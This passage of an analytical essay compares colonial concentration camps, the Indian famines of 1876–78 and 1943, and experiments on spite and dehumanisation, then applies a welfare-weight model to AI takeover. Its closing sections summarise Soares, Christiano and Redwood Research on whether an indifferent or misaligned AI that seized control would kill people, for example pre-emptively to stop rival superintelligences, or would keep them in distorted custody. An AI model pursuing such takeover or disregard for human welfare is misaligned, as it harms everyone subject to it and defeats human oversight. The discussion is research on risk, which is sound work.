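Erichsen also thinks the killing was intentional. He quotes Colonel Trench, the British military attaché, who wrote in November 1906 that it was hard to avoid the impression that the authorities would welcome the tribe's extinction.

Other officials defended the suffering without wanting everyone dead. Hans Tecklenburg, the deputy governor, wrote in July 1905 that the more the Herero suffered physically, the less they would want to rebel again "for generations to come". In the same letter he said that he was not defending Trotha's proclamation and that so many deaths were an economic loss. He sounds quite calm, and he thought deterring another revolt was worth the loss. Governor Lindequist was more paternal. He wrote in 1906 that the Herero should count themselves fortunate to learn to work before they regained their freedom.

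Kreienbaum does not think anyone planned the deaths. In his chapter in *An Unresolved Issue*, edited by Eckl, Häussler and Akawa (2024), he says the camps were meant to control the Herero, supply labour and punish. He blames the deaths on the difficulty of supplying the whole colony with food, ignorance about scurvy, and the soldiers' racist indifference to the prisoners' suffering. In the same volume, Katja Lembke reaches a similar conclusion about the period after Trotha left. She surveyed the island in 2022 with a team of archaeologists and geophysicists, and they located a prisoners' hospital with an isolation ward, latrines and a bath house, as well as dams for collecting rainwater. Hermann Nyhof, a missionary who worked among the Nama prisoners, wrote in early 1907 that the government was doing what it could.

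The hospital is good evidence against a general plan to kill, because a commander with such a plan would hardly have built an isolation ward. But it did the patients very little good. Missionaries recorded that nobody recovered there, and that prisoners hid among their families to avoid it. Bofinger treated scurvy with arsenic, opium and lemon juice, apparently without realising that only the lemon juice was likely to help. He noticed that Herero who worked in town were healthier than the Nama men confined to the island, and concluded that work helped to cure scurvy. The Herero may just have been able to find more to eat and drink in town.

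Ignorance explains less than Kreienbaum suggests. Anyone could see that the prisoners were cold, and doctors had known since the eighteenth century that fresh fruit and vegetables cured scurvy, even though nobody had isolated vitamin C yet.

Part of the disagreement comes from asking what "the Germans" intended, when different Germans probably intended different things. Bofinger seems to have wanted his patients to live, Tecklenburg wanted prisoners to suffer and remember it, and Deimling, if Laaf is right, wanted the Nama dead. Prisoners on the island were subject to all three men's decisions, any one of which could kill them.

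*A Sad Fiasco*, Kreienbaum's comparison of the German and British camps, notes that Hull also blames the violence of the German camps on the army's freedom from civilian control. Some evidence supports this. On 13 December 1906 someone raised Shark Island in the German parliament, and the Kaiser and his chancellor dissolved parliament the same day in a dispute over money for the war. But Tecklenburg and Lindequist, who defended the camps, were civilians, and it was a soldier who closed Shark Island.

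Estorff became the commander of the colony's troops early in 1907 and first saw the island while escorting the governor to Lüderitz. He had promised some of these prisoners fair treatment when they surrendered, and he refused to take responsibility for what he called "executioner's duties". After weeks of negotiation with Berlin, he had the few hundred survivors moved across the harbour to the mainland in April. The death rate fell sharply without a new medicine or a change in the law, although another 46 Nama, between 10 and 20 per cent of those still in Lüderitz, died between July and September.

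Contempt is easier to document than hatred in these camps. Bofinger cut off the heads of dead prisoners and sent them to Berlin. German anatomists then studied 17 heads from Shark Island, looking for signs that the Nama were closer to apes than Europeans were. In Swakopmund, soldiers made women prisoners boil severed heads and scrape them clean with broken glass. The anatomists regarded the dead as specimens, which did not require hating them. People who see prisoners that way are unlikely to ask whether the prisoners are getting enough meat.

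### The British camps in South Africa

In 1899 Britain went to war with the two Boer republics, whose white rulers were mostly descended from Dutch settlers. By the second half of 1900 the Boers were fighting as guerrillas. British troops burned farms to deprive them of food and put the inhabitants in camps, holding whites and Africans separately. At first the families of men still fighting got smaller rations than others, to put pressure on the fighters. The army stopped this early in 1901. Most of the deaths in the camps came later, so deliberate pressure can't account for them.

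Measles, typhoid and dysentery spread quickly through crowded tents where people had too little food and often dirty water. Emily Hobhouse, a British campaigner, visited several of the white camps in early 1901 and caused an outcry when she described them at home. The government sent a commission of women under the suffragist Millicent Fawcett, which inspected all the Boer camps and confirmed much of what Hobhouse had said.

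Kreienbaum takes his title from a private letter of 8 December 1901, in which Sir Alfred Milner, the most senior British civilian in South Africa, called the camps "a sad fiasco". Milner also told Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, that he had realised only in the past two months that the deaths would continue. He had previously attributed them to the first rush of starving people into the camps. Hobhouse had published her report in June. Milner had been among those who proposed the camps, and in December he still argued that any general would have had to do something drastic.

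No first-hand accounts by inmates or staff survive from the African camps, and few official papers exist. The figures below are the ones historians usually give, but those for Africans are much less certain.

| | Boer camps | African camps |
|---|---|---|
| Inmates at the peak | About 115,000 | About 115,000 |
| Recorded deaths | About 28,000, of whom some 22,000 were children under 16 | Just over 14,000, most of them children |
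| Likely total | Close to the recorded figure | Perhaps 20,000 or more |
| Worst month, as a yearly rate | 344 per 1,000 (October 1901) | 372 per 1,000 (December 1901) |

The death rate in the Boer camps fell to about 69 per 1,000 by February 1902 and to about 20 a few months later. Civilian officials had taken over the camps and brought in more nurses, better rations and cleaner water. The measles epidemic had also run its course, so the reforms may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop shows that most of the children who died in October 1901 need not have died, and that the government could save such children within months of trying.

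The British government tried to improve the camps partly out of self-interest. Chamberlain had been pressing Milner for improvements, and both men knew that British voters were reading about the deaths of white children. In December Milner warned Chamberlain that a few more months like these could ruin them politically.

Hardly anyone was reading about the African children who died. Neither Fawcett's commission nor Hobhouse had visited the African camps. The army wanted the men as labourers and paid those who worked, but their families had to grow food or buy it from the authorities, while Boer families got free rations. Conditions in the African camps improved, but their worst month came two months later than in the Boer camps. This is close to the best comparison for isolating the effect of contempt, because the same government ran both sets of camps in the same war and climate, and it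 gave more help to the people whom its public regarded as fellow Europeans.

Contempt can't have been necessary for mass death, though, since about 28,000 white people died too. Kreienbaum adds two similar cases. Spain forced Cuba's rural population into guarded towns in 1896, and the United States set up "concentration zones" in the Philippines in 1901. Together with the camps in southern Africa, they killed well over 200,000 people. The four armies had different traditions and served very different governments, but they all faced guerrillas and moved large numbers of people without first working out how to feed them.

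Shark Island was still an extreme case. In the worst month, people in the Boer camps died at a rate that would have killed about a third of them in a year. The same share of the Nama died on Shark Island in three and a half months.

### Temple's ration, 1876–78

The monsoon failed over much of southern India in 1876. Famine began in Madras and on the Deccan plateau and later spread to the north. Estimates of the death toll range from about 5.5 million, for the territory under direct British rule, to more than 10 million for India as a whole. Many died of cholera and malaria, which killed far more people than usual because so many people were already starving.

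India went on exporting grain. In *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001), the historian Mike Davis reports that merchants shipped a record 6.4 million hundredweight of wheat to Europe in 1877–78, enough to feed nearly two million people for a year at a pound a day each. Much of the wheat came from the north, while the hunger was at first worst in the south. Merchants could have sent it south by rail, but people there could not pay for it, because farm labourers earned no wages when there was no harvest to bring in.

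Lord Lytton, the viceroy, refused to interfere with prices or exports, and many economists of the time would have agreed with him. High prices were supposed to attract grain to the places that lacked it and encourage everyone to eat less. But high prices attract grain only if hungry people have money to buy it, and people who have no money can't buy enough to eat.

The government did provide relief, mostly as wages for breaking stones or digging canals. In January 1877 Lytton sent Sir Richard Temple to Madras to bring down the cost. Madras had been giving a working man about a pound and a half of grain a day, and Temple cut the wage to one pound and a small sum of money. Davis estimates that the pound of grain supplied around 1,600 calories, for a full day of heavy labour. He reports that officials turned people away from relief works near their homes and sent them to distant camps, so that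 only the desperate would apply. William Cornish, the chief medical adviser to the Madras government, warned that people could not live on Temple's ration. Madras raised it that spring, though not to the old level.

Temple had already shown that he could prevent a famine. When the harvest failed in Bihar in 1873–74, he imported about half a million tons of rice from Burma and fed people generously, and hardly anyone starved. He was then heavily criticized for extravagance. The *Economist* complained that he had encouraged Indians to think it was the government's duty to keep them alive. Davis thinks that Temple took the Madras job partly to repair his reputation. If so, he resembles Trotha, who seems to have cared a good deal about what the Kaiser wanted. Temple's feelings about Indians probably hadn't changed much in three years, but the conduct his superiors would praise had changed completely.

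Davis blames the deaths on free-market ideology, which he says Lytton and his colleagues held with something like religious faith. He argues that they found it easier to keep to this ideology because the people dying were Indians. Lytton told his council that India's population tended to grow faster than its food supply, which suggests he doubted that relief would do lasting good.

Tirthankar Roy, an economic historian at the London School of Economics, thinks this overstates officials' power. He argues that the colonial state was poor, had little information about harvests or stocks, and could not easily move food to remote districts. Major famines became rare after 1900, as railways spread and officials learned to recognise a famine early. The same empire was still in power and its racial attitudes were much the same, which counts against the view that those attitudes were the main cause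 of the famines.

Roy's argument works better for India's famines in general than for this one. The government had enough money and knowledge to feed Bihar in 1874, and Cornish told it what was wrong with the ration in 1877. But the later famine covered a much larger area and lasted two years, and another campaign on the scale of Bihar's would have been enormously expensive. Limited capacity might therefore explain why Temple could not save everyone, but not why he cut the food of people who had already reached a relief camp.

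### Bengal in 1943

Estimates of deaths in the Bengal famine range from 1.5 million, the official inquiry's figure, to 3.8 million, and many historians now favour a little over 2 million. Deaths went on well into 1944 because epidemics continued after the next harvest.

Japan conquered Burma in 1942 and cut off its rice exports. British officials feared an invasion of Bengal, so they removed rice stocks from the coast and confiscated or destroyed tens of thousands of boats, which fishermen and traders needed to make a living. In October a cyclone and a crop disease damaged the main rice harvest. Other Indian provinces stopped their grain from leaving. The government was also spending heavily on the war and printing money to pay for it, which pushed prices up.

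The price of rice in Calcutta rose from about 13 or 14 rupees a maund (roughly 37 kilos) in December 1942 to 37 in August 1943. The government gave priority to Calcutta's war workers, who could buy rice at a subsidised price. A farm labourer, who was already eating poorly, had no such protection. If his wage rose by a third while the price of rice rose to 2.7 times its old level, he could buy only about half as much rice as before.

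Amartya Sen, an economist who lived through the famine as a boy, built a theory on this. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he calculated that Bengal had only about 5 per cent less rice in 1943 than its average over the previous five years, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. He argued that people starved because they had lost their "entitlements", meaning the food they could get by growing it, buying it with their wages or claiming it from the state. In his account, this could happen without anyone wishing the victims harm. The army's spending raised the price of rice, and people whose wages didn't keep up couldn't afford enough to eat.

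Cormac Ó Gráda, an Irish historian of famines, argues that the shortage was worse than Sen thought. He says officials blamed hoarders and speculators when they should have been finding grain, and that the main failure was the refusal to divert food and shipping from the war. If he is right, more imports were essential. They would have helped even if Sen was right, because the government could have given the grain away or sold it cheaply to lower prices.

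Whether ships were available to carry grain is therefore important whichever of them is right. In the summer of 1943 the government of India asked London for 500,000 tons of wheat, enough to give about three million people a pound a day for a year. In August the War Cabinet offered 100,000 tons of barley from Iraq and little else. Madhusree Mukerjee argues in *Churchill's Secret War* (2010) that ships were available. She points out that Britain was building up its own stocks and a reserve for southern Europe, and that ships carrying Australian wheat sailed past India to supply that reserve. She thinks Winston Churchill and his adviser Lord Cherwell let Bengalis starve largely because they despised them.

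Churchill expressed contempt for Indians. Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, recorded in his diary that Churchill said they bred like rabbits and considered the starvation of underfed Bengalis less serious than that of "sturdy Greeks". Amery was exasperated with Churchill, but he wrote these entries at the time and had no obvious reason to invent them.

After Germany occupied Greece, Britain blockaded the country, and a severe famine followed in the winter of 1941–42. In 1942 the British relaxed the blockade and let in Canadian wheat, although this made the occupation easier for Germany. Influential supporters in Britain and America helped the Greeks. But neutral Sweden supplied the ships, so Churchill did not have to take any from the war, whereas he would have had to for Bengal.

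In April 1944 Churchill asked President Roosevelt for American ships to carry Australian wheat to India. Roosevelt refused on military grounds, with the Normandy landings weeks away. Few people attribute his decision to contempt for Bengalis, so a government could refuse ships for other reasons. Ó Gráda takes roughly this view of the British decisions. Mukerjee can reply that Churchill made the request after the worst of the starvation was over, and that he might have fought harder for ships in 1943 if the hungry had been British.

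Much of what went wrong happened in India. The Bengal government never formally declared a famine, because the official rules would then have required it to hand out rations it didn't have. Lord Linlithgow, the viceroy until October 1943, did not visit Bengal during the famine. His successor, Lord Wavell, faced the same war and the same shortage of ships, but he visited within days of taking office and put the army to work moving food and running relief. A large winter harvest also helped.

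### The price of helping

Nobody in authority is known to have wanted Indians to die in the famines of 1876–78 and 1943. The lowest estimates for the two famines add up to 7 million deaths, and the highest to about 14 million. Drought and war would have killed some of these people under even the kindest government, but the total is still hundreds of times the recorded toll of Australia's frontier massacres.

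Part of the difference is that far more people lived in India. About 58 million people lived in the areas affected in 1876–78, so even 5.5 million deaths would be a little under 10 per cent of them, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in the South West African camps. Most Indian villagers also still had some crops, relatives or savings to fall back on, while prisoners on Shark Island had only what the army gave them. When people depend more completely on a government, its inaction can kill a larger share of them.

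It is harder to say why the people in charge did nothing, but how much they would have had to give up to help is useful evidence. Let *w* again be the weight that an official gives to someone else's welfare, *G* the good he thinks help would do, and *K* what he would have to give up to provide it. He helps when *w* × *G* is greater than *K*, so if he refuses, *w* is at most *K* ÷ *G*. An official who refuses to make a small sacrifice that he thinks would save many lives must therefore give those lives very little weight. A refusal is much weaker evidence of this when the sacrifice is large.

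On Shark Island *K* was tiny, and may even have been negative, since the colony lost a quay by letting its workers die. Deimling's refusal to move the camp therefore suggests that his *w* was at or below zero. Fear that the Nama would escape and start fighting again could have raised *K*, but by March 1907 only 151 Nama men were still alive on the island, and many of the survivors were ill.

Churchill's remarks to Amery are better evidence of contempt than the refusal of ships in 1943, because he believed that diverting ships could lose him battles. In Madras, Lytton's economic beliefs affected *G*. He thought that interfering with the grain trade would do harm, and that famine relief might only postpone the deaths. A man could believe this and still care about Indians, but Cornish was warning that people on Temple's ration were starving, and a viceroy who gave their lives much weight would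 have had a strong reason to check.

Contempt best explains who got help. Officials in Lüderitz fought typhoid in the town but not in the camps, and Fawcett's commission inspected the white camps but not the African ones. Contempt explains less well why so many people died. Armies moved people without planning how to feed them, and governments put a war or a budget first, which killed Boers as well as Africans.

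An indifferent AI would not discriminate in this way. With a *w* of zero, it would refuse everyone any help that required it to give anything up, however many lives that help would save, unless it needed those people for something. Some of what brought help to the camps and to Bengal would also be missing. Estorff felt bound by a promise to his prisoners, and Wavell went to see the famine for himself. Whatever Milner felt about the children who died, he had to worry about voters who were upset by their deaths, whereas an AI that had taken control would not depend on anybody's vote.

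## Experiments on revenge, spite and dehumanisation

Historians working from archives find it hard to separate an official's contempt from his other motives. In experiments, psychologists and economists can change one motive without changing the others, but only with small harms, such as a lost payment, a burst of noise or an imagined injury.

### A broken thumb, for money or as punishment

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tested whether people are more willing to hurt those they dehumanise. They defined dehumanisation narrowly, as failing to recognise that someone can plan, feel pain and have emotions such as love and anger. Calling people rats did not count, because a person may use the word to insult someone he knows is human. They expected dehumanisation to make people more willing to harm someone for gain (instrumental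 violence), but not to harm someone they think deserves it (moral violence).

The researchers paid nearly 1,400 Americans 25 cents each to fill in an online questionnaire for the five experiments. In a survey of 187 people, some judged sweatshop goods and animal experiments. The less mind they saw in the workers and animals, the more they approved (a correlation of −0.39, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). Others judged the execution of murderers and the killing of enemy soldiers, and their approval was unrelated to how much mind they saw in the victims (−0.01). Sweatshops and executions differ in many ways, so the researchers asked another 101 people about drone strikes alone. People who saw less mind in Iraqi civilians approved more of strikes that killed civilians. Approval of strikes that killed terrorists showed no such pattern.

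In the other three experiments, people imagined hurting a stranger. In one, 363 people imagined they could anonymously break a man's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read that he was John, a 29-year-old with a mixture of good and bad traits, while others read only that he was a man. In the last two experiments, people imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or because he was evil and enjoyed making others suffer. They then rated his mind, and so did comparison groups who had not imagined hurting him.

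| Experiment | What people rated | Groups compared | Harm for money | Harm as punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb | Willingness to break it, 1 to 7 | John / "a man" | 3.90 / 4.64 | 4.13 / 4.04 |
| Pin (352 people) | The stranger's mind, 1 to 5 | No harm imagined / harm imagined | 4.46 / 3.91 | 3.78 / 3.98 |
| Pin, with the stranger asleep (362 people) | The stranger's mind, 1 to 5 | No harm imagined / harm imagined | 2.85 / 2.99 | 2.98 / 3.60 |

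People were more willing to break a man's thumb for money when they knew nothing about him than when he had been described to them. When the aim was to punish him, the description made no difference. Imagining pricking a stranger with a pin for $10 led people to see less mind in him if he was awake. If he was asleep, and seemed to have little mind to begin with, imagining punishing him led people to see more mind in him.

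The thumb experiment matters most for the claim that dehumanisation causes violence, because it is the only one in which the researchers changed how people saw the victim and then measured their willingness to hurt him. It is also the weakest of the three. The test of whether the description mattered more for money than for punishment gave a p-value of 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The change in description was also mild. Knowing nothing about a man is different from thinking he has no mind, and anyone who hears that he recruits women into prostitution already knows that he makes plans. The pin results are statistically stronger, but they concern how imagined violence changes people's view of the victim.

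Later work supports the claim about harm done for gain. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* reports an experiment in which people who came to see animals as able to feel were less willing to harm them for human benefit. Seeing the animals as more like humans was a separate effect.

### Revenge needs a victim who understands

Punishing a pimp is not quite revenge, since he had done nothing to the participants. But an avenger also thinks that his victim deserves to suffer, and usually wants him to know why. Dyer's crawling order would have been pointless if he had thought Indians incapable of feeling humiliated. Rai and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, who found that people got satisfaction from punishing an offender if he responded to the message they meant to send by punishing him.

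This gives an avenger a possible reason to stop. Estorff could say that the Herero had been "punished enough", but that phrase would have meant nothing to the builders of the Lüderitz railway, who were not trying to teach their prisoners a lesson. Someone who harms people for gain stops when he no longer gains from it, and until then, not thinking about what they feel makes it easier to harm them. Rai and colleagues suggest that comparing Jews to rats may have reduced the German public's sympathy for the victims more than it fuelled the hatred of Nazi officials.

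The experiments grew out of Fiske and Rai's theory that most violence feels morally right to the person who commits it. Their examples include a gang member defending his turf, a suicide bomber and a man who kills his sister to restore the family's honour. They trace such acts to four moral motives: unity (an attack on one of us is an attack on all), hierarchy (superiors may punish and inferiors must obey), equality (harm should be repaid with equal harm) and proportionality (people should get what they deserve).

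Dyer fits the theory well, since he thought he was punishing rebels and that it was his duty. The frontier massacres in Australia fit less well, because settlers sometimes killed thirty people to avenge one. Fiske and Rai could answer that those settlers were enforcing a hierarchy in which a white man's life counted for more. That may be right, but the theory allows four motives, so it is hard to think of a massacre it could not explain.

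### Is dehumanisation more than dislike?

The psychologist Harriet Over doubts that dehumanisation explains much violence of either kind. In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2020), she argues that even in the most notorious cases, people deny their victims some human qualities but credit them with others, rather than treating them like animals or objects. Propagandists who call a people lice may also call them traitors and criminals, accusations that only make sense against humans. On the most sceptical version of this view, dehumanising language is just a strong way of expressing dislike.

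Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, replied that Over had attacked a straw man. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, were friendlier and thought her suggestions raised questions the field needed to ask. A more substantial reply is that humanity can come in degrees. Phillips, in *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human*, distinguishes seeing someone as not fully a member of the human species from seeing him as lacking any deep commitment to good values. A killer could believe that his victims were biologically human and still deny that they were truly human. This answers the point about traitors but brings dehumanising very close to what Pinker calls demonising.

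*The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to settle the argument, pooling studies with 128,022 participants. In many of the studies, people marked how "evolved" a group was on a drawing of five figures, from an ape-like ancestor on all fours to an upright human. Support for violence correlated at 0.35 with dehumanisation but at only 0.16 with dislike. When both were in one model, only dehumanisation still predicted support for violence.

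That comparison somewhat understated the link between dislike and support for violence, because most of the pooled studies measured dislike as general coldness, which correlated with support for violence at 0.09. Where researchers had measured racist, sexist or similar prejudice, the correlation was 0.33, almost the same as for dehumanisation. Landry and colleagues therefore ran new surveys with stronger measures of dislike, among Americans, Russians and Ukrainians, Israelis and Palestinians, and Hindus and Muslims in India. They also ran an experiment on 753 Americans. They conclude that dehumanisation is distinct from dislike and can increase support for violence.

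Their results are in tension with the thumb experiment. In the pooled studies, dehumanisation was most strongly linked to support for violence when the target was a wartime enemy or someone who had broken a moral rule, the kind of victim for whom Rai and colleagues found no link. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* likewise reports that people who felt more anger and disgust at criminals also dehumanised them more. But *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, whose title states its result, supports Over.

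Much of the conflict is probably about measurement. Rai and colleagues asked whether the victim can think and feel, while the drawing measures how high people rank him. When critics objected that this definition left out too much, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) replied in *Reply to Fincher et al* that they had made it narrow on purpose. Ranking a people low is closer to what colonial officials did, and someone can do it while knowing that those people feel pain. Racial contempt could therefore make both kinds of violence easier, even if ignoring people's minds makes only violence for gain easier.

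### Destroying a stranger's pay

Economists have looked for spite by letting people destroy one another's money. Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, paid 40 students at Tilburg University to evaluate magazine advertisements. After each round of work, a student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings. The student paid nothing to do this and gained nothing from it, and the two could expect to earn the same amount. In the open version of the game, the partner could see what the student had done. In the hidden version, the experiment also destroyed up to €1.60 of the partner's money at random, so the partner usually couldn't tell whether the student or chance was responsible.

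Students destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of the open decisions and 39.4 per cent of the hidden ones. In both versions destruction jumped in the last round, when the victim could no longer retaliate. Victims retaliated at once in the open version, but in the hidden version students who had just lost a lot destroyed no more than others. Students' own earnings made no significant difference to how much they destroyed, which counts against envy as a motive. Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that people enjoy being nasty, although they allowed that some students may have expected nastiness from their partner and acted first.

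Spite, as defined at the start, means paying to harm someone, and these students paid nothing. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews later games in which harming someone cost money. In one by Abbink and Herrmann, a player gave up one unit of money for every five he destroyed, and each pair played together only once. In the version that hid the player's choice, 25.8 per cent of players destroyed money. If a player did so only because he wanted his partner to lose it, he must have valued each unit of that loss at more than a fifth of a unit of his own money, so his *w*, the weight he gave to the partner's welfare, was below −0.2. A player who enjoyed the act of destroying could have paid the same amount with a *w* of zero.

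Some of the players who destroyed their partner's money were only afraid, since 56.3 per cent of them expected their partner to do the same. About 11 per cent of all players destroyed without expecting it. Chowdhury and colleagues got almost the same figure from Americans who faced no risk of losing money themselves. The close agreement is partly luck, because destruction was free in their game, and other games in which only one player could destroy have given anything from zero to 15.5 per cent. Still, it seems that a minority of people will hurt a stranger even when they gain nothing and don't expect to be hurt themselves.

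Fear had a much larger effect in games where a first strike left the other player unable to hit back. Simunovic and colleagues found that about half of their participants struck when either side could, but only 4 per cent did when they alone could. By that comparison, fear caused about nine in ten of the strikes, as Pinker's Pacifist's Dilemma would predict. When participants could also block an attack, most of those who had struck chose to block instead.

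The spite in these games is also rather easy to remove, so it is probably not much like Trotha's motive. In one experiment, 22 per cent of players destroyed money if they had not hugged beforehand, and none did if they had.

### Stealing back

Players destroy far more in games that let them take revenge. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants, who destroyed other people's money in about 30 per cent of the decisions where they could. The figure was 60 per cent in "vendetta games", where two players take turns and each can pay to steal some of the other's money or chance of winning a prize. According to standard theory, players who start out equal and think ahead should never steal back, whether they are selfish or fair-minded. Being known to retaliate might deter the first theft, but once the stealing has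 begun, retaliating mostly makes both players poorer. The 60 per cent comes from only a few studies, and it includes opening thefts, so revenge can't account for all of it.

People who punish can also be selective. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Japanese government asked shops to close temporarily. Takahashi and Tanaka let participants reduce donations to shops that had stayed open, and participants did so at their own expense. But when they learned that a shop was following safety rules or was close to bankruptcy, they punished it no more than the baseline. Neither Dyer nor O'Dwyer looked for this kind of information about the people in the Jallianwala Bagh.

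Anger does not always make people harsher. Zeitzoff had people in two Israeli cities play a game in which a partner punished them and they could pay to destroy the partner's income. Making them angry increased retaliation in Ofakim, which had seen less rocket fire, and reduced it in Sderot, which had seen more.

### How many perpetrators enjoy it

Baumeister, in *Evil*, concludes that cruelty for pleasure is largely a myth and that most perpetrators don't enjoy what they do, at least at first. This is a rough judgement, because nobody has questioned a representative sample of perpetrators. He relied on experiments about small wrongs and imaginary situations, and on what murderers, rapists and torturers said about themselves. Someone who had enjoyed torturing people would have an obvious reason to deny it. The qualification "at least at first" matters for colonial history, because a section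 chief on the Putumayo had years in which to come to enjoy cruelty.

Laboratory work confirms that some people enjoy hurting others. PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind* describes an experiment in which participants could "grind" bugs and blast a stranger with noise, though the stranger was an actor on a recording. Psychopathy, which includes a lack of concern for others, best predicted who enjoyed it. If callous people also tend to enjoy hurting others, they are a poor guide to how an indifferent machine would behave, because the machine would not have to enjoy anything.

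### Groups, orders and other minds

Nearly all of these participants acted alone, without uniforms or quotas. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, Bauer and colleagues compared individuals with groups in which nobody could trace a decision to one member. The rate of destruction was roughly 4 per cent for individuals and 13 per cent for groups. It fell sharply when group members had to justify themselves to one another. Karakostas and colleagues found that people also destroyed more when an authority pressed them to. Both effects appeared among strangers playing for small sums. A colonial army had years to produce them and could punish men who refused, so its soldiers may have killed for reasons that had little to do with hatred of the victims.

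No experiment connects these games to genocide. Landry and colleagues acknowledge that they measured support for violence, and that people often don't act on their attitudes. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda, notes that historians often mention dehumanisation, but little quantitative evidence connects it with actual mass killing.

The results are even harder to apply to a mind that isn't human. Ignoring a victim's mind makes harm for gain easier because most people are reluctant to hurt someone they know can suffer. An AI that gave no weight to suffering would have no such reluctance, so it could predict a prisoner's pain accurately without treating him any differently. Researchers can have AI models play the same games, which is better evidence about those models than how students play them.

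## Theory: what a custodian without hatred would do

The players in these games could do each other only a little harm, and most of them cared at least a little about strangers. Arguments about AI often start from the opposite case, an agent that has enormous power over people and doesn't care about them at all. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that such an agent would leave nobody alive, so if he is right, an indifferent AI would never become a custodian.

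### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

Soares first argues that an AI could burn plants and animals for the large amount of energy they store, to get on faster with whatever it was doing. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the living things in a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The Sun has vastly more energy than the forests, but an indifferent AI could use both. It would have a reason to burn the forests as long as it got more energy from them than it used to collect them.

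The AI could also kill people without touching them. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors and kept all the light, Earth would freeze.

Soares's other main reason is that people who had just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could build a second, and the first might have trouble with this rival. He thinks killing people would be much easier than watching all of them indefinitely while they tried to evade surveillance. In the inequality for a pre-emptive attack, *D* (the AI's loss if people succeed) would be very large and *c* (its loss from making them harmless) very small, so the AI would have reason to attack even if *p* (the chance that they succeed) was tiny.

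He doesn't expect trade to save anyone either, because a sufficiently capable AI could take people apart and use the material to make a better trading partner. The number of horses fell steeply after the invention of the car, and he thinks the remaining ones are alive because some people like horses.

All of this depends on the AI giving people a weight of exactly zero, as Soares acknowledges. He believes real AIs would be indifferent because he thinks making one care even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He argues for that elsewhere.

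One commenter disputes the claim about surveillance, arguing that several superintelligent guards for each person would not use much more resources than the food and energy that keep the person alive. But this helps only if the AI already has some reason to keep people, and an agent with a *w* of zero has no reason to keep people it doesn't need.

### How little concern might be enough

In a reply to the post, Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, guesses that killing everyone would add between a billionth and a trillionth to the AI's resources. Keeping Earth habitable while the AI built its industry might slow it down by about a month. For scale, Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

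An agent helps when *w* × *G* is greater than *K*, the inequality used earlier for the famines. If *K*, what the AI gives up by helping, is a billionth of everything it owns, the AI will spare people even when *w* is extremely small. Christiano points out that humans would spend far more than a trillionth of their income, about $100 a year for all humanity, on all sorts of things, such as protecting landscapes and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects most minds to have messy preferences like these, and doubts anyone can be confident that an AI's would include nothing about the civilisation that made it.

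A slight dislike of people would be just as decisive as a slight liking, and Christiano includes it among his reasons for worry. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about one half. He thought the most likely cause was war between AIs. An AI with no rivals loses almost nothing by waiting a month, but falling a few days behind an enemy could lose it everything, so *K* would no longer be small. A fairly weak AI might also kill many people while taking over because it had no other way to control them.

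Soares and Christiano disagree mainly about whether an AI would be indifferent, and less about what an indifferent agent would do. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he doesn't count as humanity surviving.

In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gave rough odds, later revised, of about 40 per cent that a misaligned AI which took over would kill more than half of humanity, and about 20 per cent that it would kill more than 99 per cent. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also expects a large share of people to die but thinks literal extinction unlikely. It describes the subject as very speculative, and I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers. But if they are roughly right, there is a good chance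 that a great many people would live under AI custody.

### Concern of the wrong kind

Christiano addresses whether people would survive but says much less about how they would live. A custodian could care about people in ways they would hate, as Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect an AI's slight concern for people to mix with its other preferences. Even people who love nature might rid it of the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that liked having humans around might similarly want to change them.

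The page gives several examples, which it says are not predictions. An AI might grant every wish within a fixed budget of energy, so humanity would end when somebody wished for it. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years. It might satisfy all their preferences, including those for spite and vengeance. The AI would then need no malice of its own, because its subjects would supply it, as the overseers did for the directors of the Peruvian Amazon Company.

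Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to prevent extreme suffering, argues on his website Reducing Suffering that an almost aligned AI could cause more suffering than one whose only goal was to make paperclips. An AI told to create as many happy minds as possible, but with a slightly wrong definition of happiness, might fill the universe with depressed or psychotic minds. His extreme case is an AI that has learned human values perfectly but, because of a single sign error, minimises what it should maximise. A more accurate description of what people care about would then make the result worse. He calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic.

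Tomasik gives the everyday example of some Buddhists who free captive animals as an act of mercy, a custom that has become a business. Retailers take orders for birds, hunters catch them, buyers release them, and the hunters wait nearby to catch them again. People who didn't care about birds would not have paid for this.

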